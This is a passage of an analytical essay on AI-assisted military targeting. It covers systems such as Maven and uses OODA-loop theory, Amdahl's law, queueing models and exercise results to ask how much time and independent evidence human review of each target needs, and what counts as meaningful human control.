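# AI-Assisted Targeting: Speed and the Human Review of Each Target

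## The decision cycle, AI recommendations and what a check consists of

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to find, identify and rank the people, buildings and equipment that an armed force may attack. The software combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications to produce recommendations, each proposing a particular person, building or object as a target. A member of the military staff then reviews each recommendation. Review here means everything that person does between receiving the recommendation and approving or rejecting it, which may take an hour or only a glance. Ukraine, Israel and the United States use software of this general kind, and China is experimenting with it, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

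The main appeal of AI targeting tools is their speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. How compatible those two promises are depends on what the human does before deciding.

### Boyd's loop and its critics

Officers who argue for faster decisions usually borrow their vocabulary from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who taught and studied air combat. After retiring in 1975, he worked for more than a decade on briefings about how wars are won, which Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). Boyd described conflict as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the OODA loop. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works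 out what it is doing, picks a manoeuvre and flies it. By then the situation has changed, so the pilot has to look again.

The side that completes the cycle sooner is said to gain an advantage, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists and its errors accumulate. The historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, traces the Pentagon's current design for joint command and control across all domains of war to this idea.

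Boyd himself called orientation the most important part of the loop, because it shapes how a person observes, decides and acts. He made the point in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing he revised until about 1991 and his followers reissued in 2026. Orientation means making sense of what one sees by fitting it to experience, training, culture and current events. If that fit is wrong, going round the loop faster only produces wrong actions sooner. Boyd also complained that after a string of failed exercises and operations, the armed services had sought more sensors, more computers and better "fusion centers", all tied into one giant system. He wanted to rely on shared understanding among people instead, so his work is an awkward basis for promoting data-fusion software.

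The most famous evidence for the loop is weaker than it first appeared. American F-86 pilots in Korea supposedly shot down ten MiG-15s for every aircraft they lost, although the two types were roughly equal on paper. Boyd argued that the F-86's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view and its hydraulic controls allowed quicker changes of manoeuvre, so the American finished each loop first. Robinson collects later research that gives lower ratios. One pair of historians estimates 5.8 to 1 overall and only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions; another historian puts the overall figure between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1. Boyd himself told a critic that the idea came from flight tests of later prototypes. The theory may still be right, but it has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests.

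A more serious doubt for targeting concerns scale. A pilot in a dogfight observes and acts alone, while a large headquarters has many people working at different speeds, each depending on what others pass along. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that the model becomes less useful as these parts multiply, and that pressure to act quickly can magnify the damage from a bad observation. He adds that quick decisions are not necessarily good ones, since acting at the right moment may matter more than acting early. Jim Storr, a British officer who has written on command, blames slow orders on oversized headquarters, which suggests smaller staffs as a remedy as much as faster software. Some of these objections do not apply to Boyd's own late version of the loop, which has several feedback paths, but the simple version is the one that spread.

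Bryant (2003), in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, finds no critical thinking in the loop, which is the criticism most relevant to review. In his replacement, a commander first asks which parts of the plan would make it untenable if they were false, then sends people to find out whether they are false. This procedure, applied to a single target, is close to a definition of a proper check.

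### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage with computer vision and pick out possible militant hideouts. The company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system. Decision-support systems analyse data and make recommendations, while a person formally decides. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for the Maven Smart System.

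Maven first takes in radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units. It links related items and places them on one map. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. An officer can use the combined picture to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of this function in late 2024. By May 2026, the US government had barred Anthropic from military work and turned to OpenAI and other companies.

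The system also suggests which friendly unit is in the best position to attack, which munition to use and which line of approach to take. Once a person approves, it sends the target data and the firing order straight to the artillery's control software, so nobody has to retype coordinates. After the strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison doesn't show how often either group was wrong about a target.

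### One target, from detection to damage assessment

This section uses the invented example of a walled compound on the edge of a town that may hold missile launchers. A US Joint Chiefs of Staff guide for students of targeting divides the work into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results. For a single compound, the work consists of seven steps.

Detection comes first. A drone films long vehicles driving into the compound, and perhaps a radio intercept points to the same spot. Analysts used to find such vehicles by watching footage for hours. Computer vision now flags them almost at once, making detection one of the steps where software saves the most time.

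The next step is to identify what the vehicles are and what the compound is for. Software speeds this up too, by attaching a label and often a confidence score, but neither is conclusive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that image classifiers can give a wrong label with high confidence, and that a model trained on sharp images may do badly with the blurred ones available in combat. Even a correct label for a truck does not establish what the truck carries.

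Staff then compare the compound with database records and older imagery to see what earlier analysts recorded there and whether it is on the no-strike list, a register of protected sites. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, Germany pointed out that some sites are on the list for policy reasons, so attacking one would not always break the law. Software helps a good deal with this check and can make it safer as well as quicker. American air planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different commands. If a building moves from the target list to the no-strike list, somebody working from an old copy may still send aircraft to it. A single shared database prevents that error, but it doesn't help when the shared record itself is out of date.

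In American practice, the proposed target must also pass two formal tests, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe in their 2016 manual on target development. Target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind the proposal. Validation checks whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement.

In the legal and collateral-damage review, a lawyer advises on whether the compound is a lawful military objective. Other specialists choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it might kill or injure, which depends on who lives next door and on the time of day. Software can gather the maps and list the available weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who are generally enthusiastic about these tools, doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets without experienced people, so software saves only some of the time this step takes.

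A commander or an officer with delegated authority decides whether to approve the strike. Software can put the whole case on one screen, but the officer decides how long to spend judging it. After approval, Maven shortens the transmission of orders, but a missile or an aircraft still needs time to reach the target.

Damage assessment is the last step of the cycle. Analysts examine new imagery and reports to see whether the attack worked, and software now speeds up much of this reading. This step is a poor safeguard against mistaken identity. If the compound was actually a bus depot, the imagery will still show a destroyed building, and analysts may well record the strike as a success.

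Finding, fetching, formatting and sending information have therefore become much faster, while judging it has sped up far less, if at all. One risk Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list is that leaders who see how fast the software moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time judgement still needs.

### What a check consists of

Suppose the compound appears on a reviewer's screen with the label "missile storage" and a high rank. To check whether the label is true, the reviewer has to open the underlying images and intercepts. A fused display can make a case look stronger than it is. For example, three indicators on the map may all come from the same drone flight, which the reviewer can see only in the raw material.

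The reviewer also has to check how old the material is, including when the drone took the picture and when someone last confirmed the database entry. Old entries can get people killed, as in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to US Central Command's preliminary assessment, intelligence maps did not show that part of a former military base had long since become a school.

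A reviewer also has to look deliberately for signs of civilian use, because a search for missile launchers will not find them. These signs could include painted markings in a yard, a crowd at the gate each morning or an entry in a public directory. The compound's absence from the no-strike list proves little, since a clinic or school is listed only if someone has noticed it.

Finally, the reviewer needs independent evidence, which is information that does not come from the source the machine used and so can expose the machine's errors. A second algorithm run on the same photograph does not qualify. Boyd takes an example from van Creveld. In the 1967 war, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish received regular reports through the chain of command, but he also listened in on his subordinates' radio networks. This once allowed him to correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a brigadier's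 headquarters, a mistake that the formal reports alone would not have revealed.

Confirming that the form is complete is different from checking that its contents are true, although the two can look the same from outside. An American target has an electronic folder with a prescribed structure, and the 2016 manual includes a sample checklist for building one. A reviewer can use such a list to confirm that coordinates, images, a damage estimate and a legal opinion are all present, and then approve the target. This catches missing entries but not false ones. If software filled in the form, its completeness shows little more than that the software ran. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the manual's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its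 allies. The law of war also obliges an attacker to do what is feasible to verify a target.

Decision-support software could in principle make real checks easier, since it puts the images, dates and reports a click away. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge this, but they also expect the opposite effect, because officers who believe the system already cross-checks everything may stop doing it themselves.

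### Who decides, and with how much time

Maven makes recommendations but does not open fire by itself. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched on that mode.

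A weapon system has a human in the loop if it cannot attack until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it attacks unless a person stops it. Neither term describes how carefully the person reviews the target, so much of the debate has moved to "meaningful human control", a standard with several competing definitions.

The time available depends on the kind of target. *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, uses "deliberate targeting" for planned targets and "dynamic targeting" for targets of opportunity, such as a launcher that has just left its shelter and will soon move again. Planned air strikes have long run on a 72-hour cycle, with about 24 of those hours for developing and nominating targets. One cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. Delay is the time one target spends between two stages, such as detection and decision, and here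 it is the 72 hours from guidance to strike. Throughput is the number of targets a staff can process in a given period, here hundreds per cycle. A commander may want to shorten the delay or raise the throughput. *Beyond Targeting* describes, from first-hand observation, how General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated in 2003 at having to wait three or four days to hit a few dozen targets that had suddenly become urgent.

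Staff usually have time to seek a second source on a planned target, but the intelligence can go stale while the target is in the queue. Intelligence on a fleeting target is fresh, but staff may have only minutes to check it. Software that shortens the planned cycle keeps the intelligence fresher but leaves less time to check it, unless staff deliberately keep some of the saved time for review.

How people treat a recommendation matters as much as how long they have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it was wrong. A reviewer with this bias sees "missile storage", finds the images roughly consistent with it and moves on. Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that this bias could reduce the approval of targets to "a mere formality". Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a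 machine's output even when it is right. In war, it may lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct warning that the compound is a school. Reviewers therefore have to tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones rather than simply distrust it, and for that they need evidence and some time to examine it.

Every minute a reviewer spends on that evidence adds to the delay for that target and, unless the staff grows, reduces the number of targets the staff can process. Skipping the work avoids the delay, but the reviewer's approval then offers little protection against a wrong recommendation.

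## How much time review costs: calculations and military exercises

Armed forces seldom publish how long their staffs spend checking a target, so this section relies partly on simple calculations with invented numbers. These show which quantities matter most. A few military exercises provide measured figures for comparison.

### Amdahl's law and the length of the check

In 1967 the American computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up a program less than one might hope. Some of the work has to run in sequence, and that part takes as long as before. The same limit applies to any job made of successive steps. If new technology makes a share *p* of the original time *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

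speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

An invented targeting cycle lasts 60 minutes from detection to decision, including 15 minutes in which a person checks the target. Searching, fetching and formatting take the other 45 minutes, so *p* is 0.75. Software that does this work 100 times faster cuts the 45 minutes to 27 seconds. The whole cycle then takes 15 minutes and 27 seconds, which is 3.9 times faster. Even if the software took no time, the check would still take 15 minutes, so the cycle cannot become more than 4 times faster.

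| Length of the human check | Whole cycle, with all other work 100 times faster | Speed-up over 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 min 27 s | 3.9 |
| 5 minutes | 5 min 27 s | 11 |
| 1 minute | 1 min 27 s | 41 |
| 20 seconds | 47 s | 77 |

The check used to take up a quarter of the cycle and now takes up 97 percent of it. Better software would therefore give a commander almost no more speed. Making the other work 1,000 times faster instead of 100 raises the overall speed-up only from 3.88 to 3.99, while cutting one minute from the check raises it from 3.88 to 4.15. This creates pressure to shorten the review even if nobody has decided that it is unimportant.

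An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, concludes from this that militaries lose much of the benefit of the machine if reviewers redo its work, and much of the benefit of having reviewers if they don't. The calculations support this conclusion, but two details make the tradeoff less severe.

Part of a check is spent gathering material. Suppose the reviewer spends 9 of the 15 minutes finding images and old reports, and 6 judging them. If software also speeds up the search a hundredfold, the whole cycle falls to about six and a half minutes, a speed-up of 9.2, and the reviewer still has 6 minutes to judge. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This example is the best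 case for that view, which is right when the time saved comes from the search. The length of the cycle alone can't show whether a staff has cut time from searching or from judging.

The time to a strike also includes the time it takes to reach the target. If an aircraft needs 30 minutes to get there, the original process took 90 minutes in total. Fast software with a full check reduces that to about 45 minutes, and cutting the check to 20 seconds reduces it to about 31. With the shorter check, the decision is 77 times faster than it was originally, but the whole process is only about three times faster, compared with twice as fast with the full check. If the reviewer can keep checking while the aircraft is in the air, with the power to call it back, much of the check adds no delay.

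### Throughput, delay and the size of the staff

A force that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours strikes one every 86 seconds on average. That would limit each review to 86 seconds only if one person reviewed all the targets in turn. At 30 minutes per target, 1,000 reviews take 500 analyst-hours, or about 21 people working without pause for 24 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small staff for a large military. A high daily count is therefore poor evidence of careless review unless one also knows how many people reviewed the targets.

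However, the number of targets can outgrow the staff available to review them. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target is not the same as striking it, but a 30-minute review of each of the 5,000 would require 104 people at their desks day and night, or 313 people each working one eight-hour shift a day. An army could find that many people, but it would have to want to, and one of the software's main attractions is that it needs fewer people. Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding.

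Adding staff restores throughput, but a 30-minute check of a single target still takes 30 minutes whether the headquarters employs 21 analysts or 2,100. Two people can divide some of the work, with one opening the imagery while the other reads the records, but a judgement that depends on both can't be made until both have finished. However large the staff, a 30-minute check rules out a strike on a missile launcher that will drive off in 20 minutes, though the same delay hardly matters if the target is a bridge.

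For bridges, bases and other fixed sites, staff can do most of the review before a war begins. The same 500 hours would take one analyst, working 40 hours a week, about three months, and would add no delay once fighting started. The results become outdated, so somebody still has to check for changes shortly before a strike, but that takes much less work than a full review.

### What happens when targets queue

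The calculations so far assume that a reviewer is free when each target arrives. In practice, targets also wait. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer who takes targets in the order they arrive. Targets arrive at random times, and review times vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can complete *μ* reviews an hour and *λ* targets arrive each hour, the average time from a target's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

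Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes per target on average and can therefore review 12 an hour. If 10 targets arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to completed review is 1 ÷ (12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes, made up of 25 minutes of waiting and five of review. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, the average rises to two hours, with about 23 targets waiting or under review at any moment. At 11.9, it reaches ten hours. At 12 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

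Waits build up even though the reviewer has spare capacity, because targets arrive at random, often in bunches, and the reviewer can't use the idle minutes between bunches to work on targets that haven't arrived yet. Faster detection can therefore slow decisions. If software finds 15 percent more targets, raising arrivals from 10 an hour to 11.5, and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target takes four times as long to get through review, including the wait.

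In an overloaded headquarters, most of the delay may come from waiting for review, and a second reviewer drawing from the same queue can remove nearly all of that waiting without shortening the checks. If both reviewers take the full five minutes per check, the average time per target, including waiting, falls from two hours to about six and a half minutes. A hurried staff may see a shorter check as the obvious remedy because it seems to require so little, and halving the average check to two and a half minutes does double a single reviewer's capacity and bring the average time to under five minutes.

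In practice, a satellite pass or an enemy barrage can deliver dozens of targets at once, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Staffs also take urgent cases first, which shortens the wait for those cases but lengthens it for the rest. A review section running close to full capacity has long delays with or without these complications.

### Errors that get through

The benefit of a check is the number of mistakes it stops. The expected number of wrong targets approved is the number of recommendations, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those that the check misses.

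Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software produces 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A careful check that misses a fifth of the errors lets 20 through, compared with 90 for a 20-second glance that misses nine-tenths. At 30 minutes per target, the careful check takes 500 analyst-hours, while the glances take less than six, so the staff spends about seven extra hours for each wrong approval it prevents. Few people would consider that too much time to spend to avoid bombing the wrong building.

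If the machine improves until only 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, the careful check prevents 7 wrong approvals instead of 70, and preventing each one takes about 70 hours. Measured in hours, checking then looks ten times less worthwhile, even though each remaining mistake may kill as many people as before. Greater accuracy may also make the review less effective. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of experiments by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If so, the share of errors that a check misses rises as the machine's error rate falls, and multiplying the two rates as if they were unrelated underestimates how many errors get through.

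More recommendations can also cancel out a gain in accuracy. A system that is wrong 10 percent of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations. A system that is wrong only 2 percent of the time makes just as many if its speed leads a force to take up 5,000. If reviewers still only glance at the recommendations and catch 10 of the errors, 90 wrong approvals get through in both cases.

Reviewers also sometimes reject correct recommendations. If they reject 5 percent of the 900 correct ones, the force loses 45 genuine targets. Whether that matters more than the 70 errors prevented depends on what the targets are.

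### Why the evidence has to be independent

The number of errors a check misses depends on its length, but even more on what the reviewer looks at. In the earlier example of the walled compound at the edge of town, an old database entry might list the site as a missile store, even though the army has since sold it to a bus company. The software takes its label from that entry. A conscientious reviewer opens the entry, reads "missile store" and confirms the recommendation. Reading it again more slowly would produce the same result. The reviewer would have caught the mistake if the software had copied the label from the wrong entry, but can't tell from the entry alone that it is out of date.

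Some errors arise because the machine misreads a good source, and others because the source is false. Suppose that of 100 wrong recommendations, 60 are misreadings and 40 rest on false sources. A reviewer who flawlessly checks each recommendation against the machine's own sources will catch all 60 misreadings but none of the other 40, even after spending a whole day on each target.

Probability theory gives the general reason. A confirmation is worth something only if it is more likely when the target is genuine than when it is not:

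odds after the check = odds before × (chance of confirmation if genuine ÷ chance of confirmation if mistaken)

A recommendation that is 90 percent likely to be right has odds of 9 to 1. A fresh drone flight might confirm 90 percent of genuine missile stores and, through bad luck or bad angles, mistake 10 percent of bus depots for missile stores. Confirmation from the flight multiplies the odds by nine, to 81 to 1, and the risk of error falls from one in 10 to about one in 82. The old entry reads "missile store" whether the building is a missile store or a bus depot, so rereading it leaves the odds at 9 to 1, though the reviewer may well feel surer.

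The same reasoning applies to adding more checks. Two checks that each miss 20 percent of errors will together miss 4 percent, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. If they fail on the same cases, they will still miss 20 percent. Two agencies that rely on the same intercepted phone call are close to the second situation.

Getting independent evidence usually takes longer than opening a file, because a drone has to fly or someone has to find an analyst who knows the town. Carefully rereading the machine's own source is therefore a poor use of time, since it adds much of the same delay and leaves every error in the source uncorrected. The article in The Cipher Brief describes the extreme case, in which review has become rubber-stamping and the risk remains: "we have simply added latency".

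### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measured result is the XVIII Airborne Corps comparison of 20 people using Maven with 2,000 in 2003. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises. The corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding targets, identifying them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

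The small team eventually matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the invasion of Iraq. Probasco writes that many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco does not give the number of targets, the time per target, the error rate or the length of the human check, partly because Probasco thinks the details of a system in active use should not be published. The omission may also reflect what the generals wanted to know, since General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting.

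The result therefore shows a saving in labour. A staff that does the same work with a hundredth of the people is far more productive, but each target may take as long as before. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco's report for the statement that Maven cut "the time needed to accurately target by a factor of 100". The factor of 100 in the report is a reduction in people, and the report gives no measure of accuracy with it.

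The figure for 2003 is also imprecise. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff. The coalition's entire air operations centre, which was running the whole air war, had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003. If the comparison counts all of them, it compares a small specialised team with a headquarters where most people had other work.

Figures in Air Force Magazine (2003) suggest that the earlier workload was fewer than 30 targets a day. Over a campaign of about a month, coalition aircraft struck 156 fleeting "time-sensitive" targets and 686 "dynamic" ones, which were mobile and highly important. Of the 156 time-sensitive targets, 102 were in the category of weapons of mass destruction. American inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq, although the category may have included missiles that could have carried them. Even the most efficient cell in history can spend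 much of its effort on targets that do not exist, so matching its performance is little evidence that the targets were real.

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to go much further, with firing units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 had to make all of these and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. A 30-minute review of each would require 500 people working at once. The goal is not absurd, because dismissing an obvious non-target may take only a few seconds and more than one cell could share the work, but it leaves time for a real check of only a minority of cases.

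In one case during the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. A headquarters at war may not have developers close at hand, as these soldiers did.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has published more numbers. In 2025 it held three trials in Las Vegas under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, most of them from private companies, had about two weeks to write AI tools, which military staff then tried out in simulated battles. The tasks mostly involved planning, such as choosing a weapon for a given target, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. In the trial on choosing weapons, the target had already been identified when the task began. The results therefore apply directly to the planning steps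 of the cycle, but only by analogy to checking whether a compound really holds missiles.

In the first trial, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial results. With the tools, staff made decisions seven times faster, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said in a statement carried by AFCEA, a US military communications association, that the sevenfold figure referred to the average decision time of people and machines working together. It therefore includes any checking the people did, though Cannon didn't say how long that took. Some of the gain may also have come from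 practice, since the staff worked without AI first. Cannon put the machines' errors "on par with human error", which would mean that staff who get twice as many answers also have twice as many wrong ones to catch.

The second trial, in July 2025, yielded much larger but inconsistent ratios. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten plans in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared plans produced per unit of time and reported a 400-fold difference. Comparing only the total times gives a 120-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that recommendations came sixteen times faster, with thirty times as many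 solutions. In the same article, one airman said the unaided process took about ten minutes.

All three ratios describe how fast machines produce plans. General Claude said a person still had to make sure the plans would work, and nobody published how long this took. If an officer spent 30 seconds checking each of the ten plans, the total would rise to five minutes and eight seconds, and the gain over 16 minutes would shrink from 120-fold to threefold. This is another example of Amdahl's law, since the check stays slow however fast the machine produces plans.

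The volume of output also makes review harder. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's official account by Henley, reports that two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Reading one company's solutions for 30 seconds each would take more than 50 hours. The software ranked its suggestions, so an operator could read only the first few, which works well when the ranking is sound. But in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude's example of a typical error was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. A program that fails to account for clouds can make the same mistake in every plan, so the second or third suggestion does not provide an independent check on the first.

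Such errors are also hard to spot at a glance. General Claude said they were subtle, and he blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in the necessary safeguards. According to Henley's account, the software was as accurate as people. For one company's tool, 70 percent of recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. The official claim of equal accuracy is compatible with General Claude's concern, because the people were making many mistakes too.

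The third trial, in September 2025, used American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that they typically took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and that only 48 percent of those plans were "viable and tactically valid". The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans met that standard. Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

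If those percentages held in war, they would make a strong argument for the machine. Of 100 human plans, 52 would be faulty, and a careful check that missed a fifth of those would let about 10 through. Of 100 plans from the best tool, 3 would be faulty, and even a careless check that missed nine-tenths of those would let fewer than 3 through. A lax review of very good recommendations can therefore let through fewer errors than a strict review of poor ones. The argument depends on whether 97 percent of the tool's plans would still be sound outside the exercise.

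There are reasons to doubt it, most of which Ohlund himself gave in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Operators had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and work under time pressure on unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems. The company behind the 97 percent figure had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The experiment therefore compared the best of several well-prepared tools with typical operators working in difficult conditions. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

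A tool that writes these courses of action would speed up only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a staff produces an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, an assumption made only to illustrate the arithmetic, eliminating one would shorten the process by about 8 percent. The Air Force hopes to write software for the other 12 as well.

In a follow-up in May 2026, the tools combined several steps, categorising what sensors had found, matching weapons or other means to it and then proposing plans. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time, which implies about ten minutes each. This is one officer's impression, not a measurement, but it covers a whole task, including the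 work people still do. The gain is close to the sevenfold improvement of the first trial and far below 120-fold or 400-fold, as one would expect if human work now takes up most of the remaining time.

It is unknown how much of those ten minutes was spent checking. One participant in the third trial, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team something to build on, so people evidently still had a good deal of work to do after the AI finished. The published time of under a minute excludes that work. Neither account of the trial identifies who judged the plans viable or gives the time this took.

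The Air Force may already have the missing figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software in the latest DASH trial recorded how the staff carried out each step, with and without the companies' tools. The official account describes a significant acceleration but doesn't give any times or the share of plans that were usable.

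## How much a human reviewer contributes

The approval rate alone is not enough to determine how much control a reviewer had. Suppose a reviewer approves 990 of 1,000 recommendations. The reviewer may have found the only ten that were wrong, or may have rejected ten at random without opening a file. The approval rate is 99 percent in both cases.

### What makes control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". The British government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control, and in *Killer Robots* (2013) the group pressed it to explain what that meant. Article 36 wanted meaningful control over each individual attack and set three requirements. The operator must know the target's surroundings, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects and why the system suggested this particular object. A person must start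 the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 considered setting a mission's limits in advance "clearly not sufficient" on its own.

Article 36 was writing about autonomous weapons when it demanded positive action and information. Decision-support software such as Maven automatically meets the first demand, because nothing fires until a person approves. The second is much harder to meet. For example, a reviewer who sees only the label "missile storage" and a high rank doesn't know why the software picked the compound.

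In a later background paper, Article 36 (2016) argued that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. It added that the technology must be predictable and that people need a chance to intervene in time. It also worried that "an attack" might be interpreted too broadly. One attack can include several objects, but if an officer approves 200 buildings across a province as a single attack, the officer makes one legal judgement instead of 200.

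Other groups define meaningful control differently. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares four definitions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control requires "active cognitive participation" and enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, which would rule out a glance. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires informed and conscious decisions, tested weapons and trained operators, but no power to stop an attack under way. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, proposes a looser baseline that also covers software that nominates targets. Under it, control is generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" what the system produces. A glance might pass that test if people had shaped the system well beforehand. The definitions therefore disagree about whether a human must exercise control at the moment of approval.

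*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that including a human in the decision process is not enough to give meaningful control. The paper starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. People in the grip of a phobia don't meet this standard because they fail to respond to reasons, and neither do brainwashed people, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's. The paper applies the theory to people and machines working together and derives two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

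Under the tracking condition, the people and software together must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. This depends on what would happen if the facts were different, such as whether the system would register children at the site and whether the plan would then change. The philosophers describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The software in the earlier example fails in a similar way if it labels the walled compound a missile store both before and after the army sells it to a bus company. A reviewer can make up for this only if the sale would change the reviewer's answer.

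Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know the software's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the software.

A person can therefore be in the loop, and even cause the outcome, without having meaningful control. A designer or commander can also have meaningful control without approving each attack. Control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude system for an unlawful attack controls the system and is guilty of the attack.

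Tracking is a better way to judge the 990 approvals than the approval rate, because it depends on whether the reviewer would have objected to a wrong target. But it is hard to apply, since nobody can directly observe what a reviewer would have done, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how responsive a system has to be or whose reasons count.

### Putting a number on it

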